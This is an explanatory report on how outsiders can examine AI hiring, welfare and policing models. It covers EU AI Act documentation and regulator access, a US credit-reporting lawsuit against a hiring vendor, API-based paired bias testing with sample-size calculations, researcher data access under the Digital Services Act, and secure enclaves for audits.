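*Annex III*, the Act's list of high-risk uses as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, includes hiring systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It covers systems that police use to estimate whether someone will offend or reoffend, and probably those used by prison services, since the Act treats carrying out criminal penalties as law enforcement. The list also covers systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case.

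The Act's wording leaves room for a welfare agency with a model like Rotterdam's to argue that the model only picks people to investigate, and that officials judge eligibility afterwards. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency seems to have taken seriously the risk that the Act would cover its own model, because it cited the Act when it stopped using it.

EU rules leave employers less room to avoid coverage than New York City's law, which exempts a tool unless the employer relies on it heavily. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who are free to override it. The Commission still classifies the tool as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision.

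Under the text of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a vendor can declare that a system on the list poses no significant risk unless the system profiles people. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's performance at work, which most hiring models do. A vendor that claims the exemption anyway must document its reasoning and register the system. The original Act would have put a short summary of that reasoning in a public database. Amendments in 2026 removed the summary, so only an authority that asks for the reasoning will see it.

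### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for all systems listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons. Regulators' powers to inspect high-risk systems formally began in August 2026, but vendors do not yet have to write the documentation that regulators would inspect.

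Models already on sale in December 2027 are exempt from the rules until the vendor significantly changes their design. The exemption covers a type of model rather than each copy, so a vendor that sells a hiring model to one employer in November 2027 can sell it to a hundred more in 2029 without writing a file, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It is less clear how the exemption would apply to a vendor like pymetrics, which trained a separate model for each client. Such a vendor would presumably argue that all its models share one design.

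Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. Some benefit claimants may have to wait until then, and an applicant judged by an old hiring model could wait indefinitely.

### What the technical file contains

The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the contents of the file under nine headings. Some of the material, such as hardware and user interfaces, would tell a reader little about bias. The following items would be more useful for examining a hiring model:

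| Item in the file | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| What the model optimises for, the main design choices and the relevance of each parameter | The model rewards resemblance to current staff, or relies heavily on reaction time, which may disadvantage some disabled applicants |
| Where the training data came from and how the vendor selected it | Nearly all the employees in the training data are men, or work in one office |
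| Test procedures, measures of potentially discriminatory impacts, and dated and signed reports | Nobody ran the bias test, or the vendor ran it on people unlike the real applicants |
| Accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable risks of discrimination | The model predicts less well for older applicants |

Rotterdam could have described its script for checking bias, and that description might have reassured a reader, but the city had not used the script, so it would have had no dated and signed report to attach.

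The annex does not set a minimum impact ratio or specify which measure of discrimination to use, so a vendor can write an accurate file that misses a serious problem. For example, pymetrics' own researchers published selection rates that pooled all positions, which hid the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues later found in individual positions. A regulator who saw those pooled rates in a file would have had no reason to look further.

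Employers may also use a model differently from how the vendor tested it. Some pymetrics clients sorted applicants into five tiers instead of two. If an employer interviews only the top tier, an impact ratio calculated at the 0.5 cut-off would not show how that employer treats each group.

Race may be the hardest thing to cover in a European file, because data protection law generally forbids companies to process information about it. The original Act made an exception for vendors of high-risk systems that need the information to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) extend it to deployers and to vendors of other systems. The exception applies only where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Companies that use it cannot give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected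 the bias or the retention period ends. An outside researcher may be unable to repeat the test later, so the vendor's signed report could be the only evidence.

Small and medium-sized vendors, and those just above that size, can fill in a simplified form instead of compiling the full file. The Commission must design the form. How much it leaves out matters a great deal, because a vendor with few staff can still screen millions of applicants.

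A hiring vendor that builds on another company's language model cannot describe training data it has never seen. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a résumé screener takes on the vendor's duties. The chatbot's developer must then help with documents and testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a term would have to write the documentation without the developer's help. A separate EU code covers developers' documentation of the general-purpose models themselves.

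### What the public and employers can see

Vendors must register high-risk systems in an EU database, and the European Commission's *Article 71* explains that most of the database will be public. An entry for a hiring model lists the vendor, the tool's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and its instructions for use. The vendor does not have to publish the training data, the test reports or any selection rates. New York's published summaries are more useful in this respect because they give figures for each group.

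Public authorities must also register that they use a system. Private employers may do so voluntarily, according to the recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49*. A benefit claimant could therefore look up whether the welfare agency uses a particular system. A job applicant could find the vendor's entry but might not be able to tell whether the employer that rejected them used the system.

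Entries for policing and migration go into a closed section of the EU database. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* includes the recital that limits access to the Commission and national regulators. *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the items that police and border systems can leave out even there. A prisoner's lawyer therefore probably could not find the entry for a model the prison service uses to predict reoffending. If a court used a similar model, the entry might be public, because the restriction does not cover entries under the heading for courts.

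The employer gets the instructions for use. Under the original Act (archived by AGORA as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), these must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the human oversight it needs. They must also give its performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which vendors are likely to interpret in their own favour. An employer could use the instructions to ask better questions before buying, such as whether the vendor has tested the model on applicants for similar jobs. The Act does not entitle an ordinary customer to the rest of the file.

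### What regulators can demand

No outsider has to read the technical file before a hiring model goes on sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently require an outside assessor. A hiring vendor assesses its own model, signs a declaration that it complies, and keeps the file for ten years in case a regulator asks for it.

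The regulator is a "market surveillance authority", which checks whether products meet EU rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* sets out its powers. Vendors must give it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as it needs them for its work. It can get the data remotely, including through an API. With the training data, a regulator could see that nearly all the employees in it were men, instead of relying on the vendor's description.

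Source code is harder to get. The regulator must give reasons for its request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the model complies. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the data and documents, or shown that those tests and checks are insufficient. A vendor could argue at length that one more test would have been enough.

The article does not mention a trained model's weights. In Rotterdam, the journalists had the source code first but could not score anyone until they had the model file. A regulator might get the weights through its general powers over products, but listing the weights in the Act would have avoided a possible dispute.

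Article 74 also refers to data used to develop the model, not to records of the people later assessed using it. A regulator can probably demand those records under its general powers, if they still exist. Employers must keep the logs a high-risk system generates, but the minimum period is only six months. Even with four years of records, Bommasani and colleagues had too few applicants of known race to test many positions.

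The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over some hiring tools. It supervises systems made by the same company that built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems inside very large online platforms. It can order a company to provide access to its system and explain it, and can appoint independent auditors to help. These auditors work for the AI Office, however, and cannot demand access on their own.

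### Equality bodies and everyone else

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can also see documents that vendors and deployers keep under the Act. Under the 2026 amendments to Article 77, these bodies send their requests through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the vendor or deployer if necessary. The authority must act "without undue delay", but the Act sets no fixed deadline. The amendments also preserve any power these bodies already have to ask companies directly. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the law was broken, a body can ask the authority to organise a test of the model.

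An equality commission may be the reader most likely to use the file well, because it knows discrimination law and hears from people who think they have suffered discrimination. But it depends on another agency to pass on the material, and it can request only what it needs to do its job.

Independent researchers, journalists and applicants' lawyers have no right under the Act to read the technical file or examine the model, and they cannot expect the regulator to share either. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. Officials can still act on what they find. The AI Office, for example, must publish its decisions against companies, including the main content and any penalty, while protecting confidential information. A researcher might therefore learn that a hiring model did not comply with the rules without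 being able to check the calculation.

### Public registers of algorithms

A simpler approach is to publish a short description of each algorithm that a public body uses, without a technical file. The Netherlands has run such a public register since December 2022. Anyone can read it, including people the algorithms are used to assess, though entries usually give more detail about an algorithm's purpose than about its error rates.

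In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government organisations which AI systems they had. They reported 433, of which only 5% were in the Dutch algorithm register. Some of the missing systems may have been trivial, and registration was not legally required at the time. Because the organisations reported their own systems, the true total could have been higher.

The court could calculate a percentage because it had first asked for a full list. Researchers in New York could not calculate one, because nobody knew how many employers had tools that needed an audit. A legislature that creates a register therefore needs to give someone the power to ask every agency or employer what it uses, including those that have registered nothing.

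### Showing applicants their own reports

Disclosure can also go directly to the person being judged. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring vendor Eightfold in a California state court. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which the legal nonprofit Towards Justice helped file, relies on that 1970 federal law and on California statutes. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among Eightfold's customers.

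The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) was written for companies that compile reports on people's credit and character. It gives people the right to see what is in their reports, dispute it and have errors corrected, according to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*. An employer must also give applicants a copy of a report before rejecting them because of it. The plaintiffs suing Eightfold, an AI hiring platform, argue that its scores are reports of this kind. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and online activity, and gives applicants labels such as "team player" or "introvert".

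Eightfold disputes the facts and the law. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* quotes the company's statement that it does "not scrape social media and the like". In April, after the case moved to federal court, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it supplies software that employers use internally to analyse information from applicants.

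Much may depend on where the information comes from. If Eightfold gathers facts about an applicant from elsewhere and sells an assessment to the employer, it looks fairly similar to a traditional background-check company. If it only processes the résumé the applicant sent to that employer, its argument is stronger. The National Law Review adds that the court may have to consider an exemption for reports based solely on the reporting company's own dealings with the person.

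In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance saying that the law covered algorithmic scores used in hiring. Built In reports that the bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025. The withdrawal does not change the statute, but the plaintiffs now have to make their argument without the regulator's support.

Even if applicants win, they might not see their scores, because the law's general right to see one's file has an exception for "risk scores or predictors". An applicant might still get the score from the employer, which must provide a copy of the report, because the score is part of what the vendor sent. The applicant could then correct an error, such as a false statement that they had no degree, but could not tell from one report whether the model scores older applicants lower. To find that out, a lawyer could collect reports from many rejected applicants,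 but would also need the scores of those who were accepted.

Under the AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision made with the help of a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation might reveal a mistaken input, but the Act does not entitle them to a copy of the data. European data protection law gives people separate rights to their data, and EU courts have considered how far a vendor's claim to secrecy can limit those rights.

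### Can a reader rely on the vendor's account?

Documentation costs relatively little. The Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000, and the file accounts for only part of that. A reader also cannot run or copy a model from a description of it. But a detailed description may be valuable to a competitor, particularly if it covers the training method, so publishing the full file carries some risk.

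The file is a good starting point for an auditor because it identifies the data sets to request, the tests to repeat and the groups the vendor left out. Groves recommends that audit laws also require documentation about any data sets a company hands over. This would have helped in New York, where auditors had trouble telling whether a client had given them complete data.

When an organisation writes internal documents, it also creates records that outsiders can later obtain and use, as happened with the British welfare department's assessment and the French benefits agency's study.

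The main weakness of documentation duties is that the vendor chooses what to measure and how to describe it. A reader cannot check the description without other material. Researchers could question Northpointe's account of the COMPAS formula only after trying to reconstruct the formula, and Wilson and colleagues needed source code and finished models to confirm pymetrics' account.

The threat of an inspection should make vendors more careful, especially since the Act allows fines for giving regulators incorrect information. How careful they are will depend on how often regulators check the files against the data. A vendor that expects nobody to check has little reason to look for a disparity it would have to document.

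A written claim is easier to challenge than silence. If a vendor signs a report saying that it tested its model on people similar to the applicants, a regulator can later compare the test group with the applicants and show that the claim is false if the groups differ.

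## How does researcher access through an API work, and when is it enough?

An API lets an outsider check a vendor's written account of its model by running the model. The auditor's program sends an application to the vendor's server, which runs the model on it and returns the result, so the model never leaves the server. This is enough to find out whether changing a detail in an application changes the outcome, provided that the auditor can send enough applications and the server runs the same set-up that employers use, though both conditions are harder to meet than they sound.

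### How the arrangement works

The vendor first issues credentials, usually a secret key that the auditor's program includes with every request. The key identifies the auditor, and the vendor can decide what the key gives access to and when it expires. A quota limits the number of requests per minute or per day. Vendors set quotas partly to protect their servers and partly because someone with unlimited queries might be able to use the model's answers to copy it.

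The server logs every request. The vendor can use the log to spot misuse, and the auditor can use it to prove which input produced which result. But the vendor can also see the auditor's test cases in the log, such as 500 pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. The access agreement could bar the model's developers from seeing the log, so that they cannot tune the model to the test.

The auditor also needs a fixed version of the model. If the vendor updates it during the audit, differences in the results may come from the update rather than the applicants. Charnock and colleagues add that other researchers need the same version later to repeat the test. Once the vendor changes the model, the old result may no longer hold. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true,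 which can happen within days or weeks.

Some APIs also return the probability of each possible output. This helps auditors test language models that choose their answers partly at random. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to an application 60% of the time. To estimate that figure to within five percentage points, an auditor would need to send the same application about 370 times. If the API returns the probability of "yes", one query is enough. This works best when the model answers in one word. If it writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final "yes" depends on that reasoning, which may differ each time. A vendor may resist sharing these probabilities because, as Charnock and colleagues warn, outsiders can use them to work out parts of a model's design.

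API access can also include fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. The auditor uploads the examples, the company's servers do the training, and the auditor can then query the altered model without seeing its weights. This would suit a vendor that trains a separate model for each client. An auditor could upload data on a deliberately skewed set of current employees and see whether the resulting model discriminates, much as the Northeastern University team did when it tried to trick the pymetrics software.

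### Testing applications in pairs

A paired test sends the model two versions of one application that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, the signal probably caused the difference. The journalists in Rotterdam did something similar when they changed every claimant's recorded sex and compared the scores.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models from eight companies through ordinary commercial APIs. It copied the design of a field experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. For each of 6,006 real job postings, Gao and colleagues created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively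 Black one. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview, and were set to give their most likely answer instead of picking one at random.

Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers can reveal a bias. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the study, gave different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It chose the white name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, so the gap in interview rates was

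$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.1\%$$

If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953 - 443| - 1)^2}{953 + 443} \approx 186$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so a value of 186 leaves no real doubt.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. An auditor therefore has good reason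 to insist on a fixed version and to repeat the test after an update.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, got a different result for sex. They asked five language models to estimate a salary for each candidate, and every model's average was higher for the male version, by 1% to 2.8%. The two studies measured different things, since a model could select women for interview more often and still give them lower salary estimates. The male versions also used words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". A good part of the gap came from these adjectives. When the researchers gave both versions the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

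An auditor and a vendor could therefore argue over which signal is the fair one to test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes two other experiments that show the problem is bigger. In one, with 14.8 million prompts, different signals of the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, and the choice of signal could reverse the direction of the bias. In the other, none of 36 planned comparisons of names remained significant after correction, and asking a model to rank candidates instead of rating them mattered about as much as the names did. An auditor should test several signals and ask the question in the form the product uses.

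*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a version that had no name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the name signalled any of three races. Comparing only the named versions with each other would not have revealed this penalty.

Gao, Keita and their colleagues wrote their own instructions for the models, so they tested models that a hiring product might use rather than an actual product. Even with a paired test, an auditor still needs records to calculate the impact ratio for an employer's real applicants.

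### How many queries does a test need?

Auditors cannot always create pairs of inputs that differ only in sex. The pymetrics models, for example, did not take sex as an input, and an auditor could not turn a woman's gameplay into a man's by editing one field. The auditor would have to run gameplay from separate groups of women and men through the model and compare their selection rates, which takes many more queries.

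Auditors usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. The test counts an observed gap as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Because the observed gap varies from sample to sample, the true gap has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger than that to pass the test 80% of the time, which makes 2.8 in total. If the selection rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of applications needed in each group is

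$$n = 2.8^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 50% and 40%, this gives 384 applications. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so an auditor would plan for about 390. For rates of 10% and 8%, it is about 3,200 applications. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, but the auditor needs about eight times as many applications when the employer is more selective.

Both figures are for one position. An employer or vendor may use a different model or different instructions for each job, and the pymetrics records showed how much a pooled result can hide. The totals rise quickly:

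| Selection rates | Applications per group | Queries for one position | Queries for 100 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 390 | 780 | 78,000 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 | 6,400 | 640,000 |

With a quota of 5,000 queries a day, the first test of 100 positions would take 16 days and the second would take 128 days. Comparing more than two groups would take longer, as would applying the stricter threshold that auditors need when they test many positions at once.

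Testing candidates in pairs takes far fewer queries than comparing separate groups. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs, so there was little random variation to hide the effect of the name. About 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 queries, would have given an 80% chance of detecting its 2.1-point gap. If the model had advanced about half of all candidates, comparing separate groups would have needed about 8,700 applications in each group for the same chance.

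Broad studies need large quotas even when they use pairs. Keita and colleagues wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, in two roles, five questions about every version, for a total of 1,490,400 requests. A vendor could agree to an audit and then prevent it from finding anything by setting a low quota. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on commercial APIs may already stop evaluators from getting statistically significant results. A law that requires API access should therefore base the quota on the size of the gap the auditor must be able to detect.

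### When the tool runs on another company's model

Many auditors will find that the vendor does not own the model. A vendor can write instructions for a general-purpose language model, send it each résumé and turn the answer into a score. Three companies then control parts of the result:

| Company | What it controls | What can go wrong if it does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The job description, any extra instructions, the cut-off and the real résumés | The auditor tests unrealistic inputs |
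| Vendor | The main instructions, any filters and the way an answer becomes a score | The auditor tests the underlying model instead of the product |
| Model's maker | The weights, the version, the output probabilities and the overall query limit | The model changes during the test, or the auditor runs out of queries |

Anyone can pay to query the underlying model directly, as Gao and colleagues did, but the results may not apply to the vendor's product. Gao's team switched off the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's newer models, for example, and a vendor might leave it on. Karvonen and Marks found that the employer's own details also affect the results. Researchers do better to send test applications through the vendor's own system, with a particular employer's settings, so that every filter and instruction has its usual effect.

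The vendor can usually provide this access without the maker's help, but it may be unable to promise a fixed version or a large quota. Every test application uses up some of the vendor's allowance from the maker, and somebody has to pay for it. If the maker has withdrawn last year's version, nobody can rerun an application that the tool rejected then. In the EU, the amended AI Act requires a written agreement between vendor and maker, which vendors could use to secure audit queries and keep old versions available. But a small vendor has little bargaining power against a company like OpenAI or Google, so a legal duty on the makers would be more reliable.

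Even if all three companies cooperate, the auditor has to take their word that the tested system is the one employers use, unless there is technical proof.

### What outside evaluators of general-purpose models get

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models already let some outsiders test them before release. The evaluators mostly look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, but they have had to work out the same practical questions about access. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels:

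| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, including to versions with fewer safeguards, and a switch for the safety filters | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' own responses | Adds the model's internal calculations and more flexible training |
| Information | Instructions given to the model, a list of safeguards and brief statements about the company's own tests | Adds detailed test methods and settings | Adds full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
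| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code of Practice | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out what its signatories should do about the most serious risks. They must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and the Code allows any of those three standards to count as appropriate. It says at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. But it does not specify which kinds of access meet which standard. The match with the three levels is therefore Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and a developer could read the Code as requiring less access.

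Parts of AL1 would be useful for hiring models too. An auditor who can switch off a filter and resubmit the same application can tell whether the filter or the model rejected it.

In practice, evaluators get less access. Charnock and colleagues found that two outside organisations had less than a week of access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have at times offered parts of AL2, such as fine-tuning and output probabilities. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with white-box access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence when an assessment takes place and whether its results are published.

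Even the Code's 20 business days would be tight for a large hiring audit. An auditor would need a quota of 32,000 queries a day to send the 640,000 in the example above, and would have no time left to repeat a failed test.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the nearest existing example of a legal right of access for researchers. It covers data held by very large online platforms and search engines. It does not entitle anyone to query a vendor's hiring model, see an employer's records or examine a welfare agency's risk scores.

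A service counts as very large if about 45 million people in the EU use it each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists LinkedIn among the companies covered and notes that the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, in August 2026. Researchers can use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include discrimination, so a researcher might be able to ask LinkedIn for data on which users see which job advertisements. ChatGPT's inclusion probably does not help researchers study a hiring tool that uses an OpenAI model through an API, because the law covers only the search service.

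Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under the first, in force since 2023, they ask the platform directly for public data, such as posts, in a form that a program can collect. They do not have to belong to a university.

The second route, for data that is not public, opened fully in October 2025. The European Commission (2025) requires applicants to belong to a research institution, show that they need the data they request, keep it secure, and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, not to the platform. The regulator in the platform's home country decides, which for most large platforms is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If it approves the researchers, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.

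The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that handing the data over would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the research, so it cannot simply refuse. The regulator decides whether to accept the change. Mondaq lists mediation and an appeal as possible further steps. The regulator can withdraw access later if the researchers break the terms.

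This looks like a sensible compromise for hiring models as well, but it has barely been tried. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Regulators had approved none by mid-September, Bruns reports from a conference in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Nobody yet knows how regulators will treat a platform that claims trade secrecy.

So far, security requirements have mainly been an obstacle for researchers. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team describes requesting data from TikTok, waiting about 80 working days and then failing five of seven criteria. The Irish regulator found, among other things, that the team had neither shown it could keep the data secure and confidential nor justified how much data it wanted. Careful vetting protects the people the data describes, but academics studying a hiring model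 could lose half a year to it, and the vendor might have replaced the model by then.

Enforcement has been more active on the first route. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first non-compliance decision under the Act according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that €40 million of it was for obstructing researchers. For the first five months X had no process for handling applications and granted none. Only three employees worked on applications, part-time, and in May 2024 X accepted 4.7% of them. Rejected researchers could pay $5,000 a month or more for the same data. The Commission considered the quotas for accepted researchers too low, and told X to provide free access without undue delay and let researchers ask for a larger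 quota.

In October 2025, the Commission also made preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over researcher access. Meta settled a separate complaint about how users report illegal content on 30 November 2026, but the findings on researcher access remain unresolved, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*.

X had been legally required to give researchers access for more than two years before it was penalized for not doing so, even though it is one of the most closely watched companies in Europe. A hiring vendor that few people have heard of could stall for longer. Any similar law for hiring models would need deadlines for the vendor and the regulator, a minimum quota, and someone researchers can complain to if they don't receive an API key.

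### Testing without permission

Researchers can also test hiring without an API or the employer's consent, and Kline, Rose and Walters needed neither to send their applications. But their method measures an employer's whole hiring process, including any human recruiters, so it cannot show whether a model caused a gap. It also takes up the time of recruiters who think the applicants are real. And researchers who test without consent cannot demand a fixed version of the model or see its output probabilities.

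Terms of service often forbid this kind of research, for example by banning false profiles or automated data collection. The plaintiffs in *Sandvig v. Barr* were academics who wanted to test employment websites for race and sex discrimination by posting fictitious job seekers and jobs, against the sites' terms. One of them, Christo Wilson, later led the audit of the pymetrics code. The researchers feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under that statute, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution under it.

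The ruling does not bind other courts, and it covers only criminal law. A website can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract, and so can a company that sells access to a language model. The company can cut off a customer whose queries look suspicious, as those in a paired test easily could, since the test consists of thousands of nearly identical requests.

Supporters of a legal safe harbour want a law that stops companies from suing researchers who act in good faith, or closing their accounts, because of their research. Brundage and colleagues favour a narrow version that protects only people who follow established good practice and still allows a remedy for anyone the research does real damage to. For hiring tests, good practice might include limiting the number of fictitious applications per employer and promising to withdraw them quickly.

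The Commission's decision on X already creates something similar for public platform data. Marsh and Seiling report that X may not use its contracts to ban eligible researchers from collecting such data automatically, and that they do not need X's permission first. X can still block a program it does not recognise, and the researchers must then show that they qualify.

A safe harbour would help most with job sites and language models that anyone can sign up to use. It would help less with a screening tool that requires an employer's login. Researchers could send applications to the employer without fear of a lawsuit, but they would see only who got an interview, and would still need the vendor or a court order to learn the scores.

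## How can outsiders test a model they may not copy?

Testing through an API exposes the auditor's test cases to the vendor and does not prove which model is running. APIs also rarely let an auditor work with a model's weights or applicants' records, because the vendor fears that copies will leak. A secure enclave reduces that risk by letting the auditor run tests where the weights and records are kept. Some enclaves are supervised rooms, and others are protected areas of a computer's memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. A vendor can also keep the model private and give the auditor a mathematical proof of how the model treats two groups.

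### Supervised rooms and remote access

For decades, statistics offices have let researchers use confidential records under supervision. To use the US Census Bureau's research data centers, a researcher must get a project approved, pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can mean up to five years in prison. The researcher works on the bureau's own system, which does not allow copying or emailing, and staff check every table before it leaves. Britain's Office for National Statistics runs a similar service, which approved researchers can often use from their own offices over a connection that shows the data on screen without transferring the files.

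Staff check the tables because a table can reveal information about people without naming them. If six Black applicants applied for a job and the tool rejected all six, the table shows what happened to each of them. Many centers therefore withhold figures based on fewer than about ten people. They may also have to withhold a second figure, because an auditor who knows that 506 Black applicants applied across all jobs, and 500 for the other jobs, can find the missing six by subtraction.

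Companies in US patent and software lawsuits use a stricter arrangement for source code, usually under a court order. The company loads the code onto a computer with no internet connection, often at its lawyers' office. The other side's expert reads it there and may take away only a limited number of printed pages. Reading the code is enough to work out what it does. A hiring audit would also need the trained model, thousands of applications and permission to run the model on them.

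Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries that would suit such a room, including screening and escorting visitors and banning wireless connections on their devices. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. These measures take staff time, and a small vendor might have to assign one of its few engineers to supervise for weeks.

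The vendor has to trust the auditors not to use what they remember, and the auditors have to trust whoever set up the test environment. Pymetrics set up the virtual machine for the audit of its code, so the company controlled what the auditors found there. A regulator or university could host the machine instead.

In another version, the researcher never sees the real data. They write a program using made-up records in the same format, and the holder reviews the program and runs it on the real records. Amsterdam did much the same for the journalists who studied its welfare model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which outside researchers used privacy-preserving software to study the video platform Dailymotion's private viewing data. *third party evals*, by the research group EleutherAI, reports a demonstration in which outsiders queried a non-public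 training dataset. An auditor could use this method to learn whether nearly all the employees in a hiring model's training data were men, without opening anyone's file. But the auditor still has to trust that the holder ran the program unchanged and on the complete data.

### How a computational enclave works

Some processors can supply evidence of which program ran. They encrypt the program's memory with a temporary key, which the chip creates at the start and destroys at the end. They also produce an attestation, which is a signed hash of the software the chip has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character in the file. The chipmaker burns a secret number into each chip for signing the hash, and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signature.

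A hash helps only if the auditor knows which program it belongs to. The programmers can publish their source code and make sure anyone who builds it gets an identical file with the same hash.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a vendor and an auditor can use such a machine when both have something to hide:

1. They agree on the test, and one of them rents the machine. That party can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
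2. Each asks for an attestation and compares the hash with that of the software they agreed on.
3. If necessary, each uploads a mock version of its material, so that the other can write code that works with it.
4. The vendor uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test set.
5. Each reviews the other's code. Either side can black out secret parts if software confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
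6. Once both approve, the machine runs the test.
7. It releases the result to whoever they agreed should get it.

### Two pilots with AI companies

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used the small public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. The process took 28 minutes even with everyone on the same call, though transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

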